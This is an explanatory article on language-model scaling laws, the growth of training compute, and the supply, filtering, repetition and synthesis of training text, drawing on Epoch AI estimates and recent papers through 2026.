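The constants apply to a particular kind of text, model and training method. The value of E, for example, applies only to one way of dividing text into tokens. The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also depend on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research from DeepSeek which found that this ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

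A difference in method can look like a difference in data. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Chinchilla's researchers estimated that the best model for Gopher's computing budget had 40 billion parameters when trained on DeepMind's own collection and 73 billion when trained on C4, a public collection of web text. However, the first estimate came from the faulty formula and the second from the valley method. Another of the team's methods gave 67 billion for DeepMind's collection, so the choice of text probably made little difference here.

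Extrapolating beyond the fitted runs is riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that Chinchilla's formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. But when the researchers fitted it only to runs that used less compute and predicted those that used more, the errors grew with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes an alternative formula, reports a similar pattern. In several tests, the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times as large for the runs furthest outside the fitted range as for runs inside it.

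Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets than a straight line would predict, so even the model sizes they recommend may be too large. They also fitted their formula to runs with almost no repeated text, so it doesn't cover training on the same text many times.

### From loss to capability

Researchers can predict a model's loss well without knowing what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. An improvement in loss can also affect tasks unevenly. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored 14 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But it got the same score on PIQA, the test of practical physical knowledge, and did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including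 formal logic and college mathematics.

Many researchers predict a model's score on a test (often called downstream performance) in two steps, first from compute to loss, then from loss to the score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on the second step. After a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

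A model's loss doesn't always predict its score on a given task, partly because the loss averages over every token and only some tokens matter for that task. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same compute on different mixtures of text can also perform differently on the same task. Most earlier work on predicting scores had not taken this into account.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss, and reports that this works on several popular benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lourie and colleagues, because prediction is easier for a developer who keeps the same recipe from small models to large ones than for someone looking for a rule that holds across many recipes and tests. *Predicting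 Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula, since a model's score can depend on how much relevant text the prompt contains as well as on the model's training.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a single formula to predict how accuracy will change, because accuracy rises with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and falls on a few. The network learned from the records of publicly available models. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network needs accuracy scores from earlier in a model's training, so it is better suited to forecasting how a run will continue than to choosing a model's size before training begins.

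## Computation: how much is used and what made it grow

Scaling laws give developers a reason to use more training compute as long as they have enough text to go with it. Few developers now publish how much they use, so most figures are outside estimates. When developers keep the numbers needed for C ≈ 6ND secret, researchers usually work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × top speed of each chip × utilisation

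Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run uses. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs.

One of its examples is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 "V100-days", which is the number of Nvidia V100 chips multiplied by the days they ran. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With 30% utilisation, the estimate is:

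2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

With 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². It also assumes 16-bit numbers, because OpenAI didn't state the number format, and chips are slower with more precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose description also omits the format, the choice of format could change the result by a factor of four.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It expects 90% of the "confident" ones to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, and 90% of the "speculative" ones to be within a factor of 31. For example, it labels its GPT-4 estimate "speculative" because the details of the hardware and training time come from second-hand reports.

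When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Researchers can't use these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, because the estimates are themselves based on test scores.

### A billion times AlexNet's compute

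| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 670,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 140 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to 200,000 chips running for about seven weeks. The estimate is uncertain because it was based on what was known about Grok 3, assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training since, and public statements that were often vague.

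Training compute grew by an average of about five times a year from AlexNet to Grok 4. Epoch AI fitted trends to many models and found similar rates. Compute for notable models grew 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, the rate was 5.3 overall but about 4.2 after 2018. As a check, Epoch AI projected growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3, which gave 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is within that range.

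At these rates, compute doubles every five or six months. In 2018 OpenAI reported that it had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Growth then slowed, and GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. If compute had kept growing tenfold each year, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have needed about 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 16,000 times as much as Grok 4.

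The choice of endpoint explains part of the difference. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself and used most of its compute to simulate them. Epoch AI leaves it out of the preferred trend because including it makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

Developers also started from a low base. According to OpenAI, most large results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics cards, so researchers could expand quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Epoch AI suggests that this became harder beyond about 10²² FLOP, when training began to need large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident in this explanation. Within weeks of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at that rate would soon become unaffordable.

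### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in computation among the largest models since 2018 into three parts. The shares in the table are calculated from logarithms because the yearly growth factors multiply.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

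The three factors multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2 measured directly, because some of the numbers are missing for many models. Utilisation may have added a little to the growth, as it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with an estimate.

Nearly three-quarters of the growth in computation therefore came from using more chips and running them for longer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

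### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that relies on built-in human knowledge. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could make use of ever more computation.

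Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in a human understanding of the game, and he recalled their dismay when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from their own games. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, AlexNet and its successors replaced hand-designed features with learned ones.

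Sutton chose examples from fields in which general methods had already won, and his claim that they are "ultimately" the most effective doesn't specify when. A company that needs a working product this year may still do better by building human knowledge into its system, which he accepted can help in the short term.

The main objection is that people had to invent the winning methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that convolutional networks, a leading example of general learning, rely on human design to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. New methods have also greatly reduced the computation needed for the same result. OpenAI calculated that the Transformer surpassed an earlier translation network, seq2seq, with 61 times less training compute. AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, with eight times less.

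Some of the most important inventions didn't need record amounts of computation either. By OpenAI's estimate, the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for AlphaGo Zero in the same year. (That leaves out experiments the researchers didn't report.)

These facts show that computation alone is not enough, but they fit a narrower version of Sutton's claim. The Transformer contains no rules of grammar, and much of its value is that it lets many chips work on a text at once, so research of this kind helps developers use more computation. In his lesson, Sutton warns against putting research effort into knowledge of one field, and he gives no figure for how much of AI's progress came from computation.

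### Why unlabelled text could absorb more computation

A developer can use more computation on a dataset by training a larger model or by going through the examples more times. Both eventually stop helping if the dataset is small, because the model starts to memorise the examples.

If the 570,000 labelled sentence pairs in SNLI average 30 tokens each, the whole dataset has roughly 17 million tokens. A model of GPT-3's size would use about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train on it once, and would need nearly 18,000 passes to use as much computation as GPT-3's training. GPT-3's developers could use that much computation because they had 300 billion tokens of text to train on.

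The earliest very large runs support this explanation. According to Epoch AI, the first two models to exceed 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both game-playing programs from 2017. Their developers could generate as many training games as they had the computation to simulate. But simulated Go games teach a program only about Go, while text covers a wide range of subjects. Language models reached the same scale in 2020 and soon became the majority. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists 221 models known to exceed that threshold, of which 198 were language models.

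Unlabelled text was one of several causes of the growth in computation. Developers also needed the Transformer, which let them spread the work over many chips, and investors willing to pay for those chips. Without the much larger supply of examples that unlabelled text provided, they would have had little use for the extra chips in training language models.

### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

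GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to advances in post-training. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

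In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it depends on the test. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more time, experiments and post-training data than OpenAI had.

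A smaller final training run doesn't mean OpenAI used less computation overall. Epoch AI put the company's spending on computation for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because developers could not keep expanding post-training at that rate for much more than a year before it took up most of their training compute. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, so this prediction can't yet be checked.

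Spending and data-centre capacity are the best available substitutes for direct figures on computation. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About 80% of the data center estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

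Neither measure gives the size of a training run, because companies also use their chips for experiments and for answering users, and a single site can handle several jobs at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could train GPT-4 more than 20 times a month. Developers could therefore do much larger training runs than GPT-4's.

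### Physical and financial limits

Longer training runs can't keep adding to the growth in compute for long. GPT-4 took 90–100 days to train, and at the recent rate of increase, runs of that length would reach a year in a little over three years. Runs much longer than that are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Chips and algorithms improve during a long run, so a developer who starts later with better ones can catch up, and competitors may release several models before the run ends. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 4.2, unless developers added chips faster.

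Chip supply could become another limit. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that chip production would allow a training run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. If the largest runs grew four to five times a year from Grok 4, they would reach 5 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030, so chips would run short only if production were towards the low end of Epoch AI's range. But Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If the largest runs keep growing faster than that, they will take a growing share of the world's chips.

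Power capacity at individual sites is growing more slowly than training compute has grown. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, a little over twice the capacity of the largest site in November 2026. More efficient chips will make up part of the difference by doing more computation per megawatt.

A lack of money hasn't yet stopped the expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt, most of it partially guaranteed by Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips involved. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest portion backed by Broadcom and 8.5% on a portion without its backing,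 though the second is also due later. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But this is a single case, and the arrangement depends on large suppliers being willing to carry much of the risk.

If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $39 billion in 2030, close to Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computation in late 2026. Spending across the industry is already much larger. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, and argues that greatly accelerating chip production from that level would require dramatic changes to the economy.

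## Data: amount, selection and the supply of text

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030, would need about 580 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. That is 16 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-1.7B. Developers get most of their text from the web and throw away much of what they collect.

### From web pages to training text

Developers of leading models seldom explain how they prepare their training text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented every step in preparing FineWeb, a collection of English web text that they built at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. To test each choice, they trained over 70 small models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, on different versions of the data and compared the models' average scores on eight benchmarks.

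Penedo and colleagues started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. Common Crawl's text-only version of each page includes a lot of menus and other clutter, so they extracted the text again from the original pages, and models trained on the result did clearly better. They then used a blocklist to remove adult sites, a small classifier to keep only English, and simple rules to remove repetitive or low-quality pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

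The next step was to remove duplicates, since many web pages are copies or near-copies of others. FineWeb's program breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short codes from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight codes match in any group. If the pages have a fraction s of their combined five-word runs in common, each code matches with probability s, so the program catches the pair with this probability:

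1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That is about 5% if half the runs are shared, 77% if three-quarters are, and over 99.9% if nine-tenths are.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. Penedo and colleagues first removed every page that also appeared in a later snapshot. This cut the oldest snapshots by up to 90% and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates left in. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online longer and so appear in more snapshots. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot gave better results and left 20 trillion tokens.

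The last step filtered the text with rules about its form. An older dataset, C4, had dropped every line without a final punctuation mark, which raised scores but removed about 30% of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues adopted most of C4's other rules and looked for milder replacements for this one by comparing the good and bad versions of the 2013 snapshot. They chose three, one of which drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

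| Step | Tokens left | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, language and basic rules | 36 trillion | Clear improvement over unfiltered text |
| Removing duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Matched RefinedWeb, a strong earlier dataset |
| Rules about the form of the text | 15 trillion | Surpassed C4 |
| Keeping only educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | MMLU from 33% to 37%, ARC (school science questions) from 46% to 57% |

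FineWeb contains only web pages, but developers often mix web text with books, research papers, Wikipedia and computer code, and the proportions affect performance. In research cited by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Will we run out of data?*, raising the share of web text in an open collection called The Pile to between 40% and 70% improved results substantially. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that adding Python code to a limited supply of English text could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no code.

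### Labels in the filters

Human judgements help determine which pages go into a pre-training corpus, even though nobody labels its tokens. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", roughly upvotes minus downvotes. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on those pages, Wikipedia and books, and used it to pick out similar pages from Common Crawl.

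FineWeb-Edu uses a model's ratings instead of people's. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3, Meta's chat model, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. Several people had voted on every picture in ImageNet, whereas Llama 3 rated one page for every 33 million tokens in FineWeb.

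The researchers still decided what counted as quality. They told Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They also tested the classifier only against Llama 3's ratings, so its F1 score of 82% doesn't measure how often teachers would agree with it.

A filter like this improves some abilities more than others. FineWeb-Edu has more pages about education and history than FineWeb, and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting social media and general web text. The largest gains were on MMLU and ARC, which consist of exam-style questions, so these gains partly reflect the training text's similarity to the tests.

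### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the stock of public text written by people. They took the size of Google's index as a guide to the number of pages that search engines can reach, and used Common Crawl to work out how much text an average page contains:

tokens = number of pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

At 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, 250 billion pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. The number of pages is very uncertain and could be as high as 1.2 trillion. Allowing for this and the other uncertainties gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

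Villalobos and colleagues made two adjustments to turn this into an effective stock. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. They also assumed that training on the same text several times could make it worth three to five times its length. The adjustments largely cancel out, leaving around 400 trillion tokens, of which only about 100 trillion are unique.

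The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on available computation, and concluded that developers would use the full stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers trained models on five times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, they would use up the stock about a year earlier.

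The team had earlier estimated that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 if developers followed Chinchilla's ratio, as cited by Muennighoff and colleagues. The team's later estimate puts the shortage further off and counts filtered web text as a good substitute for books and other edited sources.

The published sizes of training sets from 2025 and 2026 are below the later projection. Growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens would give about 58 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 33 trillion. Closed developers may use more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), says leading models use tens to hundreds of trillions, but he gives no source. If the largest training set in 2026 had 33 trillion tokens and the size kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would reach 400 trillion in about 2029, still within the forecast range.

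The supply of new text is growing far more slowly than the demand for it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, four times the computation calls for twice the text.

### Repeating the same text

The cheapest way to get more from a limited supply is to train on it several times. Each pass through the data is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters once on 178 billion tokens, and the same model for four epochs on 44 billion. Repeating the text raised the loss by only 0.5%. From some 400 training runs, they derived a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

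effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. Four epochs are equivalent to one epoch on 3.7 times as much text, 16 epochs to one on 10.5 times as much, and 40 epochs to one on 14.9 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much text, regardless of the number of epochs.

This formula underestimates the loss under heavy repetition, because in it another epoch can never raise the loss. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorise the text, and its loss on new text rises. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added to Chinchilla's formula a penalty that grows with the number of epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. To test it, they trained the model that was optimal under each formula for 500 million unique tokens and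 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeated text as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The best number of epochs also depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that when the supply of text was fixed at a billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the supply grew in proportion to the model. This explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate repetition less well. A second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% of the same amount of fresh text, and later epochs were worth less.

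Researchers agree less about how large the model should be. For 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts the lowest loss at only 164 million parameters, though they fitted it to models with at most 361 million. The two teams also used different training settings, which can have a large effect. Lovelace and colleagues, for example, could cut their penalty by about 70% with stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder.

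Chai and Xiong got worse results when they concentrated the repeats on fewer passages. This may explain why deliberate repetition can help even though removing duplicates from web text also helps, since web text can contain hundreds of thousands of copies of one page.

The more strictly developers filter text, the more they have to repeat what remains. A developer who used only FineWeb-Edu would need about 25 epochs to reach V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues tested FineWeb-Edu with 350 billion tokens, about a quarter of the collection, so they didn't need to repeat any of it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites research that compared repeating good text with using new text of lower quality, and concluded that the benefit of filtering depends on how much computation is available. A large training run may need a looser filter than a small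 one.

### Spending more computation on each token

Kim and colleagues studied how well a model could be trained on only 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited. With standard settings, adding either epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss. With weight decay up to about 30 times as strong as usual, the loss kept falling as the model grew, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

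They did better by training several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and data order, and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Separately trained models probably pick up different patterns in the same text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also reports that such groups, called ensembles, can outperform a single wider or deeper model with the same total parameters.

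Kim and colleagues estimated that combining all these methods would reach a given loss with 5.17 times less data than the standard approach. This figure is a projection for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, and 200 million tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of V4-Pro's training text. But much of the gain was available at a practical size: a single model with 300 million parameters, trained to copy an ensemble of eight such models, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

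On a collection of mathematical web text, an ensemble of models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens did better than standard training on 73 billion. This suggests the methods may be useful first in subjects with little text, where developers already have far more computation than data.

### Text written by models

A developer can also produce training text by having a model write something new or rewrite existing pages. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rewrite web pages and write textbook chapters on topics sampled from the web.

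Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on the original web text, and models trained only on textbooks did worse. But when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone.

This saving was measured against unfiltered web text, which left more for rewriting to clean up than FineWeb would have. It also leaves out the computation needed to write the new text. A model with 7 billion parameters uses at least 14 billion operations to write each token, while training a model with a billion parameters takes 6 billion per token. Since only a third of the mixture is rewritten, writing and training together take about 11 billion operations per token on average. For a single model of that size, the saving therefore falls from five to ten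 times to roughly three to six times. Training several models on the same rewritten text makes the saving larger, because the text only has to be written once.

A smaller model may be able to do the rewriting. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes turn web pages into mathematics problems, tables, tutorials, and lists of questions and answers. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal amounts of rewritten and original text. When the rewritten text was mathematics problems, the average score on 12 benchmarks was 15.3 if a model with a billion parameters had written them and 14.8 if a model with 27 billion parameters had. Training on the original pages alone gave an average of 11.8.

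The model that rewrote the pages was no larger than the one being trained, so the gain can't have come mainly from a stronger model's knowledge. The new format seems to have made the same information easier to learn. Some of the gain may also have come from the new text's similarity to the tests, which included mathematics problems and questions about tables. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, which changes the wording more than the structure, gave a score of only 13.1.

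Developers already use these methods on a large scale. Niklaus and colleagues report that one project rewrote 2 trillion tokens, and *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as an innovation in GPT-5. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the subject, but the independent experiments also support rewriting as long as developers keep plenty of original text.

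### Copying a stronger model

Developers can use distillation to give a model abilities without collecting the data that first produced them. Patel thinks this is why openly available models have stayed only about four months behind the best closed ones, a figure he takes from Epoch AI. Anyone can collect answers from a public chatbot and train on them, but the answers don't reveal its architecture or training settings. He concludes that data must account for most of the leaders' advantage, since otherwise their rivals could not catch up so fast. Published research and staff who change employers could also help rivals catch up, so the short lag is only indirect evidence for his conclusion.

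The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy, but can make a better teacher by combining several models, as Kim and colleagues did, or by running one model for longer on each answer. Both methods use computation to get more out of existing data.

### Model collapse

If models learn from text generated by other models, errors could build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The outputs became more uniform and less realistic, an effect the researchers called model collapse.

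Rare facts are the first to disappear when models train on text generated by earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency generates 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does and the next model trains only on those documents, neither it nor any later generation can recover the fact. Over many generations, more and more rare facts disappear this way.

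Mixing in human-written text restores the lost facts in each generation. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including Shumailov's own and one by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, that found such mixtures reduce the problem. The studies are consistent because the severe collapse occurs when synthetic text replaces the original text, whereas developers normally add synthetic text to the original.

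Kang and colleagues looked for early signs of collapse in their much larger experiment. Rewritten pages caused no deterioration at the scales they studied, but mixtures containing textbooks showed some of the patterns the theory predicts. This fits the explanation above, since a rewritten page keeps the facts of its source, while a textbook chapter contains only what the model has already learned. Their experiment covered only one generation, so it can't rule out slower damage over many generations.

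It is also getting harder to tell which text people wrote. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Only some of this gets onto the web. Developers can still use Common Crawl's older snapshots, but those contain nothing about recent events.

### Private, licensed and newly written text

Private text could roughly double or triple the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the text.

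Developers also pay publishers and websites for access to their archives. These may contain better or more recent text, but they are small compared with a full training set. An archive of 10 million articles averaging 1,000 tokens each would have 10 billion tokens, or 0.03% of V4-Pro's training text.

Paying people to write enough general text would be impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies do buy demonstrations from experts for post-training, where much less text can be useful.

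### How much text people need

People learn from far less text than any of these methods could supply. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 165,000 times as many, and Patel's range for leading models would put the ratio anywhere from 50,000 to over a million.

One objection is that evolution had already trained the human brain. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may have produced a good way of learning, but the genome is too small to store the knowledge in a trained model. Another objection, which LeCun also makes, is that people also learn through their senses. Besides the example of blind people, Patel points out that deaf people who rely on sign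 language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, yet are just as intelligent.

A third objection is that larger models need fewer tokens, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as the largest models have parameters. Chinchilla's formula sets a limit on how much this could help. For a model trained with the best split between size and data, the extra loss from limited size is β/α times the extra loss from limited data. An infinitely large model would remove the first of these, so it could reach the same total loss with less data, by a factor of:

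(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to about 8.5 with the published constants and 7 with the corrected ones, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives. The formula describes models trained for one epoch, so it doesn't include the savings that Kim and colleagues found with repetition and ensembles. If the 8.5 could be multiplied by their 5.17, V4-Pro would still need several thousand times as much text as a person, but the two savings probably overlap.

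The comparison is also between different ranges of knowledge. V4-Pro's training text covers many languages and professions, and acquiring one person's knowledge would not take 33 trillion tokens. In an online reply to Patel, oneill c accepts the size of the gap but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". After pre-training, a model can learn some things quickly from its prompt, as GPT-3 did with word puzzles.

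Patel answers that trained models still need far more examples than people do to learn a new professional skill. AI developers pay hundreds of experts to provide material for a single skill, while an experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another language. He accepts that this inefficiency may not matter much commercially, because a company can train a model once and use it in billions of conversations. It matters more for unusual work, where there are few examples to train on.

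### Whether a data shortage would stop progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it. The essay is about a possible period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. It considers the amount of data, its quality, and whether it covers the necessary skills.

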